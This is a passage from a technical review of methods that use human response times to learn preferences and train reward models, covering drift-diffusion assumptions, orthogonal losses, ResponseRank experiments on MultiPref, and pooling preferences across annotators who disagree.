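They began with artificial problems in which ten random options had five features each, and the two best options were also the two most alike. Every method received the answers to 50 questions, however long they took. As preferences became stronger, the choice-only method at first made fewer mistakes, because the best option stood out more, and then made more, because the choices became too predictable. Favouring close questions helped when preferences were moderately strong, but the researchers gave the program the true utility function, which would be unknown in practice. When preferences were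 very strong, too few close questions were left. The method that used response times did better than both, especially for strong preferences.

### Results with simulated and real answers

Li and colleagues then built more realistic problems from three experiments. In the first, people chose between gambles that each gave an equal chance of winning either of two foods. The second was Clithero's snack experiment, and the third was the one Fudenberg and colleagues used to test for falling barriers.

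| Experiment | Simulated people | Options per person | Average barrier | Average non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gambles | 42 | 31 to 95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Snacks against a reference | 31 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Pairs of snacks | 39 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, then used it to simulate that participant's answers to the program's questions. They ran each method 300 times per simulated participant for each time budget. Slides from their conference talk show results for budgets between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

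In all three tests, the program picked the wrong option less often when it used response times. The choice-only version that favoured close questions did worst of these three methods. Li and colleagues suggest this is because close questions take longer and because the program cannot identify them in advance. The second reason seems more important, because close questions still provide more information per second in the drift-diffusion model. Two other estimators that relied on log-odds, including one that combined choices and times through a square root, performed less consistently than the regression.

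These tests show that the method works if people behave like the model. The simulated people had constant barriers, never lost concentration and always took the same time to read a question. But Fudenberg and colleagues had found falling barriers in almost everyone in the third experiment. The researchers also adjusted some settings by hand, such as the number of seconds to hold back, after seeing how well they worked. Someone using the program with a new person could not do this.

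Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used the real response times from the food gambles. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to infer a person's preferences from a few of her choices, without further training. One version saw only the choices, and the other also used the ratio of choice to time. They tested how well the model predicted the choices of a small group of participants left out of the training.

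| Examples of the new person's choices | Correct predictions, choices only | Correct predictions, choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to a new person from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified network that averages the choices and applies one fixed linear formula to the result. Logistic regression can recover a linear utility function from choices alone if there are enough of them and the questions vary enough. In practice, response times help by reducing the number of choices needed, and the results for the food gambles are consistent with this. For people similar to those in the training data, the improvement with 16 examples was smaller, from 67.5% to 71.0%. With only 42 participants, the exact size of either improvement is uncertain.

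## Training a neural reward model on choices and times

Developers of chatbots and image generators usually train a large neural network on a fixed set of comparisons, often with a single answer to each, rather than choosing questions for each person. Sawarni and colleagues designed a way to use response times in this setting. They assume the basic drift-diffusion model, with the same utilities and the same barrier for everyone. Like Li and colleagues, they start from the fact that, when the barrier is 1, preference strength equals the mean choice divided by the mean decision time.

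### A simple loss and its weakness

Let X stand for a pair of options and r(X) for the difference between the scores that the reward model gives them. Let t(X) be an estimate of the mean decision time for that pair, which a second network can learn from the recorded times. The mean choice should equal r(X) × t(X), so the obvious penalty for each answer, or loss, is the squared error

(c − r(X) t(X))².

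Any error in t(X) causes an error in r(X). If the true drift is 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean decision time is 0.482. If the second network overestimates that time by 20%, giving 0.578, the best-fitting r(X) is 0.964/0.578 = 1.67. More comparisons will not correct this error unless they also improve the time estimate.

Mean decision times are hard to estimate, partly because single decision times are noisy. The means also follow a more complicated pattern than the utilities. Even if a person's utility rises in a straight line with money, her mean decision time peaks when the two amounts on offer are equal and falls as the difference between them grows.

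### How the correction works

Sawarni and colleagues add a term that contains the observed decision time, T, and a first rough estimate of the reward difference, r0(X). The new loss is

(c − (T − t(X)) r0(X) − r(X) t(X))².

If t(X) is too high, the observed times fall short of it on average, so T − t(X) is negative on average. For a pair with a positive r0(X), the new term then raises the target that r(X) t(X) has to match, which offsets the overestimate. With many answers to one question, the best-fitting r(X) has

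error in r = (error in r0) × (error in t) / t(X).

The table applies this formula to a question with a true drift of 2.

| Estimated mean time | Rough estimate r0 | Result of the simple loss | Result of the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too high | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 10% too high | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 20% too high | 2 (correct) | 1.67 | 2 |
| Correct | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

Between the first row and the second, both mistakes halve. The error of the simple loss also roughly halves, while the error of the corrected loss falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. The corrected loss is Neyman-orthogonal, which means that small mistakes in the helper estimates, here t(X) and r0(X), have almost no effect on the quantity the researcher wants.

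The proof depends on how a small error in either helper estimate changes the slope of the loss with respect to r(X). An error in r0(X) changes the slope in proportion to T − t(X), which averages to zero when t(X) is right. An error in t(X) changes it in proportion to c − T r0(X), which averages to zero when r0(X) is right, because the mean choice equals the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. So only the product of the two errors moves the best-fitting r(X).

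### Training in two stages

The basic procedure is:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a rough reward model on the choices alone, using the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. Train another network to predict decision times.
3. On the second half, use these two networks to calculate r0(X) and t(X) for every comparison. Keep both networks fixed and train the final reward model with the corrected loss.

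The split matters because a large network can memorise its training data. If the time network had memorised that one person took 1.3 seconds to choose between one pair, T − t(X) would be zero for that answer, and the correction would do nothing. The researcher can also swap the halves so every comparison helps train the final model. A simpler variant trains all the networks on the full dataset, but its theoretical guarantee is weaker.

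The time network is optional. In the drift-diffusion model with a barrier of 1, the mean time is tanh(r)/r, so a researcher can estimate it by substituting r0(X) for r. If the barrier is unknown but the same for everyone, another version of the loss replaces r0(X) with an estimated mean choice divided by an estimated mean time. The final model then learns utilities divided by the barrier, which rank the options in the same order as the original utilities.

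### What the theory promises

The first result covers linear utility functions. Sawarni and colleagues compare the variance of their estimate with that of a choice-only method as preferences get stronger. For a single question with a barrier of 1 and drift r, the choice-only variance is cosh²(r) divided by the number of answers. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, grows exponentially. The variance of their estimate is r/tanh(r) divided by the same number. Raising the drift from 3 to 6 multiplies the choice-only variance by about 400 and the variance of their estimate by about 2.

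This contrast is greatest when every question has a clear favourite, but most datasets also contain some close questions. If a single weight determines every drift and the drifts are spread evenly between −S and S, the choice-only variance grows roughly as the cube of S for large S, rather than exponentially. The new method's variance grows only slightly faster than S, so in theory response times still help a great deal.

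The second result gives an upper limit on the average squared error of the final reward model, and it covers flexible models, including neural networks. The limit has two main parts. The first depends on how flexible the model is and how many comparisons it learns from, much as it would if the researcher already knew every mean decision time. The second comes from errors in the helper estimates and shrinks faster than those errors do.

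The guarantee requires that the networks can represent the true utilities and mean times, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that preference strength has an upper limit. The proof also needs a cap on recorded times, because a drift-diffusion decision can last any length of time. The cap introduces a small error. With a barrier of 1, for instance, capping times at 3 seconds lowers an indifferent person's mean time from 1.00 to 0.97.

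Strong preferences still cause some difficulty because the rough reward model, r0(X), learns from choices alone. The upper bound on its error contains a factor that grows exponentially with the maximum preference strength. With enough data, the correction makes this factor unimportant, but with a small dataset and strong preferences, r0(X) may be so inaccurate that the theoretical guarantees are weak.

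Sawarni and colleagues describe their method as matching an oracle that knows every mean decision time in advance. The two match in how fast their error falls as data accumulate, but the oracle's error can be much smaller because the mean time already reveals preference strength. For a drift of 3, an oracle using the simple loss would have about one thirty-fourth of the new method's variance.

### Experiments with simulated times

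Sawarni and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In all three, they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

The first experiment used linear utilities with 5 or 10 features. The researchers drew random weights and random pairs of options, then varied the overall size of the weights. For each size, they averaged the error in the estimated weights over 10 datasets. The error from the choice-only method grew rapidly as the weights grew. The corrected loss consistently had the smallest error of the three methods.

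In the second experiment, random three-layer neural networks supplied the true utilities of options with 10 features. For each amount of training data, the researchers created three such networks, trained each reward model four times and tested it on 3,000 new pairs. The corrected loss again did best. The theory requires that the reward models be able to represent the true utilities exactly, but these probably could not, because their hidden layers were smaller than those of the networks that generated the utilities.

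A further test with networks of this kind used 2,000 comparisons and treated the barrier as unknown. It measured squared error and regret, which is the utility lost by following the reward model's recommendations instead of always picking the better option. Results for three of the 11 barriers are:

| Measure and barrier | Choices only | Simple loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, barrier 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
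| Squared error, barrier 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Squared error, barrier 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, barrier 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, barrier 1.5 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| Regret, barrier 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Compared with using choices alone, the corrected loss reduced squared error by 29% at the lowest barrier and 50% at the highest. This fits the earlier finding that response times add most when people are cautious and their choices are consistent. Regret fell less, by 15% and 18%. Nearly all of that reduction came from using response times rather than from the correction, since the simple loss had almost the same regret overall and slightly lower regret at two of the 11 barriers. The correction seems to matter more for measuring preference strength than for picking the better option.

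The third setting used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that people had generated from written prompts. The researchers treated the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true utilities and simulated choices and times from the score differences, rather than using the real human choices in the dataset. They then trained a four-layer network on numerical summaries of the prompts and images and tested it on 10,000 new comparisons. Over three repetitions for each amount of training data, the corrected loss had clearly lower squared error and regret than either alternative. Learning from these images is harder than learning from random points, but the simulated data provide no new evidence about people.

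Simulations like these are good for checking the mathematics. They show that networks can learn the helper estimates well enough for the correction to work, with realistic inputs and limited data. Because the true utilities are known, researchers can also measure the error in preference strength directly, which is impossible with real people.

These simulations, like Li and colleagues', can't show how much human response times would help. Only preference strength and the model's own noise affected the simulated times, so any method that used the times correctly was bound to gain from them. A harder test would add reading times, different levels of caution and falling barriers to the simulated data, then fit the same basic model. Real response times would be better still, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out that standard datasets for training language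 models do not yet record them.

### Whether the extra stage is worth it

The likelihood of response times contains an infinite series, but the series does not have to involve the drift. The quadratic loss that Echenique and colleagues use therefore needs only the observed choice and time, and a neural network can learn from it in one stage, without r0(X) or t(X). In slides for a conference talk, however, Sawarni and colleagues justify their approach partly by calling the likelihood intractable because of the series.

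The corrected and quadratic losses are closely related. Suppose a researcher repeats the second stage, each time using the latest reward model as r0(X). If this process converges, r0(X) equals r(X), and the error inside the corrected loss becomes c − T r(X). The quadratic loss drives the same error toward zero on average. The only difference is that the corrected loss multiplies the error by t(X), which gives slow questions extra weight.

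When the drift-diffusion model holds exactly, the extra weight is a slight disadvantage. The quadratic loss is then equivalent to maximum likelihood, and with many answers its estimates have no more variance than those from the corrected loss. If a single parameter determines all the drifts, and half the questions have a drift of 0.5 and half a drift of 3, the corrected loss needs 17% more answers than the quadratic loss for the same precision, while a choice-only method needs about 11 times as many. The final stage of the corrected method also uses only half the answers if the researcher splits the data without swapping the halves.

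An interruption can also cause a larger error with the corrected loss than with the quadratic loss. Suppose there are 100 answers to questions with a drift of 2, and a phone call stretches one decision to 60 seconds. The quadratic loss would estimate the drift at about 0.9. With correct helper estimates from other data, the corrected loss would give about −0.5, reversing the preference. The cap on response times that the proof requires also reduces this error in practice. With a cap of 3 seconds, both losses would give about 1.9.

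The extra stage mainly protects against errors in an estimate that the quadratic loss does not use. Both losses depend on the same ratio of mean choice to mean time, so a falling barrier would cause errors with both. The quadratic loss seems the better starting point for linear utilities. The choice is less clear for neural networks, because how well they train depends on more than asymptotic variance, and neither paper tests its loss against the other's. Echenique and colleagues have the advantage of having tested their loss on recorded human choices and times, though the improvement was modest.

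### A wrong non-decision time

An appendix to the May 2025 version of the paper claims that a mistake in the non-decision time has only a second-order effect on the estimated reward. This would be another important benefit if it were real, because a researcher who subtracted slightly too little time for reading and clicking would hardly need to worry.

A short calculation shows that this is wrong. Suppose the researcher subtracts 0.1 seconds too little from every response time. The observed T is 0.1 seconds too high, and the time network learns from these values, so t(X) is also 0.1 seconds too high. The two mistakes cancel in T − t(X), and the correction has nothing to correct. But t(X) also appears by itself in the last term of the loss, where its error remains. The result is

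estimated r = true r × true mean time / (true mean time + 0.1).

For a drift of 3, a mistake of 0.1 seconds gives an estimate of 2.31. Halving the mistake to 0.05 seconds gives 2.61, which reduces the error by a little less than half. Leaving in half a second gives 1.20, the same as the uncorrected ratio.

The method's protection fails because of the cancellation in T − t(X), which the appendix gives as a reason for the method's robustness. The theorem the appendix relies on covers errors in the estimated mean time when the observed times are correct, but a wrong non-decision time changes both the estimated mean and the observed times.

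Calculating t(X) from the formula tanh(r0)/r0 does not solve the problem. It removes the error from the estimated mean time, but every observed time still looks too long, so the correction lowers the reward too much. With a true drift of 3 and a perfect r0(X), leaving an extra 0.1 seconds in each observed time gives a reward estimate of 2.10. Leaving in half a second gives −1.52, so the reward model would prefer the wrong option.

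### Extending the method to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because, for a model trained against a reward while being kept close to its original version, the reward can be recovered from how the probabilities of its answers changed. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

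r(X) = k × [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)],

where k is a constant that the developer chooses. If training makes A more likely and B less likely, the implied reward for A over B rises.

Sawarni and colleagues suggest putting this implied reward into the corrected loss:

1. Train a language model with ordinary DPO, on choices alone. Its implied reward is r0(X).
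2. Calculate t(X) from r0(X) with the formula tanh(r0)/r0.
3. Train a new language model with the corrected loss, with its own implied reward as r(X).

For example, suppose the first model implies a reward difference of 1 in favour of A, so the predicted mean decision time is 0.76 seconds. If an annotator chooses A after 0.3 seconds, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.92, and this target pushes the second model to favour A more strongly. If she takes 2 seconds, the target is −0.31, which slightly favours B even though she chose A. These targets are very noisy, and the method relies on averaging over many comparisons. With the quadratic loss, the target after 2 seconds would be 0.5, and a choice of A would never favour B.

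The researchers list this extension as future work and report no experiments on it. It would be an awkward first use of the method because it relies on the formula for mean time, the version most sensitive to errors in the non-decision time. In the example, leaving more than 0.76 seconds of reading time in the response times would reverse the average preference, and people take far longer to read two chatbot answers.

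## Using only the order of response times to train a reward model

The corrected loss of Sawarni and colleagues requires every decision time in seconds, so reading time left in by mistake can reverse its estimates. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank, which uses only the order of a person's response times. As with the condition in *Time Will Tell*, a researcher therefore does not need to subtract a constant non-decision time or estimate a barrier. The method also works when each question has only one answer, as in most feedback datasets.

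ResponseRank assumes that faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences within a stratum, a group of comparisons similar enough for their response times to be compared. It does not assume this between strata.

### Turning response times into a ranking

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into strata, such as one for each annotator. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), participants' median times to choose between two chatbot responses ranged from 21 to 137 seconds, so mixing annotators could easily hide any effect of preference strength.
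2. For each comparison, subtract the reward model's score for the rejected output from its score for the chosen one. This is the predicted strength, s. It is negative if the model disagrees with the annotator.
3. Sort the comparisons in each stratum from fastest to slowest.
4. Add an anchor, an imaginary comparison with a fixed strength of 0, at the end of each ranking.
5. Train the reward model so that its predicted strengths fit these rankings.

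The reward model learns from the anchor which outputs people chose. Without it, a model could fit the order of response times perfectly while scoring the rejected output higher in every comparison, as long as the gap between the two scores was smallest for the fastest choices.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings that fills the places from the top down. The chance that an item takes the next place is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the items not yet placed. The product of these chances is the probability of the whole ranking, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

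Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with four comparisons:

| Place | Response time | Predicted strength (s) | e^s | Chance of taking this place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 5.47 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 2.72 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 2.46 | 48% |
| 4 | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Anchor | none | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first chance, for example, is 5.47 / (5.47 + 2.72 + 2.46 + 1.65 + 1) = 0.41. The product of all the chances is 0.043, so the loss is 3.15. If the model had predicted the same four strengths in the opposite order, with 0.5 for the fastest answer and 1.7 for the slowest, the loss would be 5.03. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 1.30 in both cases, because it ignores the times. (The second and third answers took equally long, so their order here is arbitrary. In training, the method puts tied answers into separate rankings.)

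If a stratum contains only one comparison, the ranking consists of that comparison and the anchor. The probability of this ranking is e^s / (e^s + 1), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), the Bradley–Terry formula. A researcher can therefore mix timed and untimed comparisons by giving each untimed one its own stratum.

### How the ranking changes training

An untrained reward model gives all outputs similar scores, so every predicted strength starts near 0. The slope of the loss at that point determines how strongly each comparison moves the model towards the annotator's choice. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the slope has a size of 0.5 for every comparison. When two comparisons are ranked by response time, it is 0.67 for the faster one and 0.17 for the slower, so the faster one initially has four times as much influence.

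In a ranking of four, the forces are 0.80, 0.55, 0.22 and −0.28. The negative force means the slowest answer at first pushes the model towards the output the annotator rejected. In a ranking of ten, the slowest three answers all do this. The effect is mild if those answers were slow because the annotator was nearly indifferent. But if she was sure of her choice and was slow only because something interrupted her, the model at first learns the opposite of what she said. Longer rankings therefore extract more information from response times when these are reliable, but also do more damage when they aren't.

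The Plackett–Luce model also implies that, of two comparisons whose strengths differ by 2, the stronger should come first 88% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model with a barrier of 1, drifts of 1 and 2 correspond to Bradley–Terry strengths of 2 and 4, which also differ by 2. But in the earlier calculation, the stronger preference produced the faster answer only about 66% of the time. So although ResponseRank needs no formula linking strength to seconds, its loss treats single response times as more reliable than they would be even in an ideal experiment.

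### Scoring strength separately from order

A reward model can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about how strong the preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model predicts preference strength. Across random pairs of options, it correlates the size of the true utility difference with the size of the predicted difference, ignoring which option is better. A score of 1 means the predicted sizes are exactly proportional to the true ones, apart from a possible added constant, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

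Suppose three options have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, so the absolute differences between pairs are 1, 2 and 3. A model that scores them 0, 2 and 3 ranks them correctly, but its differences for the same pairs are 2, 1 and 3, which have a correlation of 0.5 with the true differences. A model that scores them 0, −1 and −3 gets every choice wrong but has a correlation of 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change either correlation.

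The two abilities are harder to separate than this example suggests, because a higher correlation can come from better ordering as well as from better estimates of strength. If true utilities follow a bell curve, a model that knows only the options' ranks and spaces its scores evenly would already have a correlation of 0.94. The measure also requires the true utilities, which researchers know only in simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a choice-only model on a large dataset and using it as a substitute for the true utilities when testing methods on smaller samples.

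### Results with simulated response times

In the main simulations, each option had 20 random features, and a random neural network determined its utility. The reward models learned from 50 comparisons and then predicted 200 new ones. The researchers divided the comparisons into five groups, as if they came from different annotators, and multiplied each group's response times by its own random number. One group's times could easily be ten times as long as another's.

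They generated the answers in three ways. The first had no noise, so every choice was correct and stronger preferences always produced faster answers within a group. The second used Bradley–Terry choices and noisy times, and the third used the drift-diffusion model. About 8% of choices were wrong in each of the last two.

As a control, the researchers also shuffled the response times randomly among the comparisons but left the choices unchanged. If a method does as well with shuffled times as with real ones, it has learned nothing from the times. The table shows the share of new choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 repetitions.

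| Method | No noise | Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, groups pooled | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Regression on raw times | 64.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

ResponseRank needed between 61% and 83% of the comparisons to match the accuracy of choice-only training on the full set. The reduction was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, from 50 comparisons to about 41. The Pearson distance correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in that case, and from 0.53 to 0.67 or 0.68 in the other two cases.

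When the times were shuffled, ResponseRank lost its entire advantage and became about nine percentage points less accurate than the choice-only method. Its advantage had therefore come from the times and not just from a different loss function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the shuffled results as a sign of robustness because accuracy stayed above chance. For someone deciding whether to use response times, the nine-point gap seems more important, since it shows that uninformative times can lower accuracy much more than informative times raise it.

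Pooling the groups also hurt performance. According to the paper's text, the pooled version scored slightly above the choice-only baseline, but in the paper's tables it scored four to six points below.

The regression converted each time directly into a preference strength. It used the exact formula that had generated the times in the first two datasets, before random multipliers were applied, and still did worse than ignoring the times. When the researchers removed the differences in speed between groups, the regression became slightly more accurate than ResponseRank on those two datasets (83.2% against 81.5%, and 81.8% against 80.7%). On the drift-diffusion data, where the regression's formula was wrong, ResponseRank was still more accurate (78.0% against 76.3%). Ranking the times is therefore slightly less accurate when the researcher knows exactly how strength affects speed, but researchers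 never know this for real people.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the ranking loss on three simulated robots and a driving task, using known differences in reward instead of response times. The resulting reward models were usually slightly more accurate. With noise-free rewards, the systems trained on them scored higher in three of the four tasks, but there were only five runs of each and the differences were often within the margin of error. These experiments support the loss but provide no evidence about response times.

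### The test on real language-model feedback

In MultiPref, a public dataset, 227 crowdworkers compared 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each pair, and two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant subject. The annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight, and the dataset records how long each annotation took.

Kaufmann and colleagues removed pairs with a response longer than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which left 9,846 pairs. They set aside 2,000 of these for testing. For each remaining pair, they picked one of the four judgements at random, to imitate ordinary feedback, and discarded ties, which made up 26% of all judgements. This left about 5,800 comparisons to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They repeated the procedure 30 times with different random splits.

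For the response-time version, they formed strata from annotators and eight ranges of text length. Because they expected noisy times, they used rankings of at most two comparisons. Splitting the data so finely left some comparisons without a partner, and these contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. (One appendix gives their share as 2% and another as 14%. The second also lists 2% for strata based on annotators alone, so 14% is probably right.)

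The other versions ranked comparisons by stated strength, by agreement between annotators, or at random. The researchers tested every model on the 2,000 MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in practice.

| Training method | Accuracy on MultiPref | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
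| Choices only, three passes through the data | 70.9% | 52.6 |
| Choices only, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1 |
| Random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7 |
| Response times | 72.4% | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 75.4% (with half the training data) | 55.6 |

Using response times lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 5.4 points compared with using choices alone, and did no better than using random rankings. On MultiPref itself, response times seem to have raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but random rankings raised it by almost as much, probably because any ranking makes it harder for the model to memorise its training data. Stopping the choice-only training after two passes helped more. Without the random control, a researcher looking only at MultiPref might have concluded that response times helped.

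### Agreement and stated strength as alternatives

Ranking comparisons by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. The agreement measure gives each clear preference a weight of 1 and each slight preference a weight of 0.5, subtracts the weighted votes for the less popular response from those for the more popular one, and divides by four. For example, two clear votes and one slight vote for the same response, plus a tie, give 0.625. The measure therefore reflects both agreement and stated strength, though changing the weight of slight preferences to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference.

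Agreement scores were reliable enough that full rankings, which averaged 4.6 comparisons, did better than rankings of two. But when the researchers shuffled half the scores, full rankings fell below the choice-only baseline, while rankings of two declined much less.

The model trained with agreement matched the choice-only model's RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer comparisons, but it needed about 2.8 times as many judgements because each comparison was judged four times instead of once. A developer who pays for each judgement would probably do better to collect new comparisons. The same number of judgements would cover all the comparisons once or a quarter of them four times. The results for 20% and 30% of the data suggest that the agreement model would score about 39 if trained on that quarter, compared with 52.6 for the choice-only model trained on all of them. Agreement is more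 useful when a developer already has several judgements of each pair.

In that case, ranking also seems a good way to use them. The obvious alternative is to train a Bradley–Terry model to predict the average opinion instead of a single choice. This lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 0.4 points, and a similar version that used the agreement score raised it by 0.5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

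Agreement is still an imperfect measure of preference strength. All four annotators would probably reject both the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice described earlier, so their agreement could not show that they objected more strongly to the medical advice.

Stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Each ranking paired a clear preference with a slight one, and slight preferences were more common, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired. Stated strength does give some information about how reliable a choice is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better" rather than "much better".

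### Why response times did not help

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's extra questions affected its response times. Besides choosing a response and stating how strongly they preferred it, the annotators rated how helpful, truthful and harmless the responses were and gave reasons. An annotator with a strong preference might have finished slowly because she had a lot to explain.

The researchers also examined the response times directly, using agreement between annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. For a typical annotator, response time correlated with agreement at only −0.08. With a correlation that weak, if you guessed that annotators agreed more on the faster of two comparisons, you would be right about 53% of the time. The correlation may be weak partly because agreement is an imperfect stand-in, since one person can feel strongly about a question that divides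 the group.

Response time correlated much more strongly with text length (0.47) than with agreement. Agreement was also slightly lower for longer texts, so length explained part of the correlation between response time and agreement. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened that correlation to −0.05.

Changing the strata did not make the method work. The researchers tried no strata, strata based on annotator alone, and strata based on both annotator and length, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 length ranges. The RewardBench 2 results hardly changed. Without strata, accuracy on MultiPref was even lower than with random rankings, perhaps because some annotators were fast and careless, so their choices looked like strong preferences.

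The extra ratings are a plausible cause, but removing them might not be enough. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds, while choosing and annotating both in detail took 455. If MultiPref was similar, annotators spent most of the recorded time reading and comparing the responses, so reading time would still be a problem with a simpler form.

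To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly give annotators either a form that asks only for a choice or one with MultiPref's extra questions, then measure the correlation between response times and agreement on each form. With 400 comparisons per form, the standard error of each correlation would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.08 from 0.3. A cheaper version would keep the existing form but record when each click happens, so that researchers could subtract the time spent on ratings and reasons. If the correlation stayed near 0.08 in both tests, reading would be the more likely explanation.

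### Other timed judgements of text

Some evidence suggests that response times are more informative in simpler tasks. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators scored each educational conversation, taking a median of 4.1 seconds per decision. Some recorded times exceeded 24 hours, presumably because people had left the page open. After the researchers cleaned the data, response times had a correlation of 0.32 with disagreement between annotators. This is about four times the size of the correlation in MultiPref, as Kaufmann and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the annotators were scoring single conversations rather than choosing between two responses, and they had far less to read.

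*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. In the study, 300 people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers blurred the text except where the person pointed the mouse, so they could record what people read and for how long. After choosing, people answered only one other question, a multiple-choice one about the reason for their choice.

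People who spent longer reading tended to agree less with the other annotators, which fits the idea that close choices take more time. But re-reading a response was associated with higher agreement. People re-read in 54% of the trials, most often returning to the response they then chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were checking their decision before submitting it. Checking adds time even though the preference may already be clear, so the total response time includes both hesitation and confirmation. The study did not use these times to train a reward model, and the blurred text probably changed how people read.

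Time spent on each answer can also help predict which one a person prefers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and estimated gaze through webcams while people compared answers from two chatbots. In 695 comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, and adding features such as reading time and position raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, partly because people had to scroll through long answers.

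These recordings are evidence of which answer a person prefers, but ResponseRank already has that information and needs evidence of how strong the preference is. Total time would have been a poor measure of strength in this study, because participants had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each task. But the same kind of recording could show when a person finished reading both answers. A researcher could then rank comparisons by the time from that moment to the choice, and use shuffled times to check whether the ranking contains any information.

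## Pooling answers from people whose preferences differ

Developers usually train one reward model on answers from many annotators, as if they all had the same utility function. When people disagree, a large group's mild preferences can hide a small group's strong ones. Response times can reveal the strong preferences, but simply adding them to the usual methods is not enough.

### A majority with mild preferences

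Suppose many people each choose once between x and y, and everyone has a barrier of 1. Seventy per cent prefer x with a drift of 1, and 30% prefer y with a drift of −4. The average utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so y is better on average, assuming that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Yet about 62% of people choose x.

The ratio of mean choice to mean decision time, which correctly measures a single person's preference, also favours x here. The pooled means are 0.233 for choice and 0.608 for time, so the ratio is +0.38.

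| Group | Drift | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Share of people | Share of total decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer x | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 s | 70% | 88% |
| Prefer y | −4 | −1.00 | 0.25 s | 30% | 12% |

The pooled ratio weights each group's drift by the time that group spends deciding, which gives 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 4 ≈ 0.4. People with strong preferences decide quickly, so they get less weight than their share of the population. The quadratic and corrected losses described earlier are based on the same ratio, so they would have the same error. The 2021 theorem in *Time Will Tell* would not settle the question, because y leads among the fastest answers.

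### Borda counting and the limits of choices

More choices would not help, because if everyone had a drift of 0.24 towards x, 62% of choices would also go to x, and a researcher who saw only anonymous choices could not tell this population from the divided one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank options by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Their proof covers people who always choose the option they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

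With several options, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices ranks them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives, and it shares its name with a well-known voting rule. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of reader:

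| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
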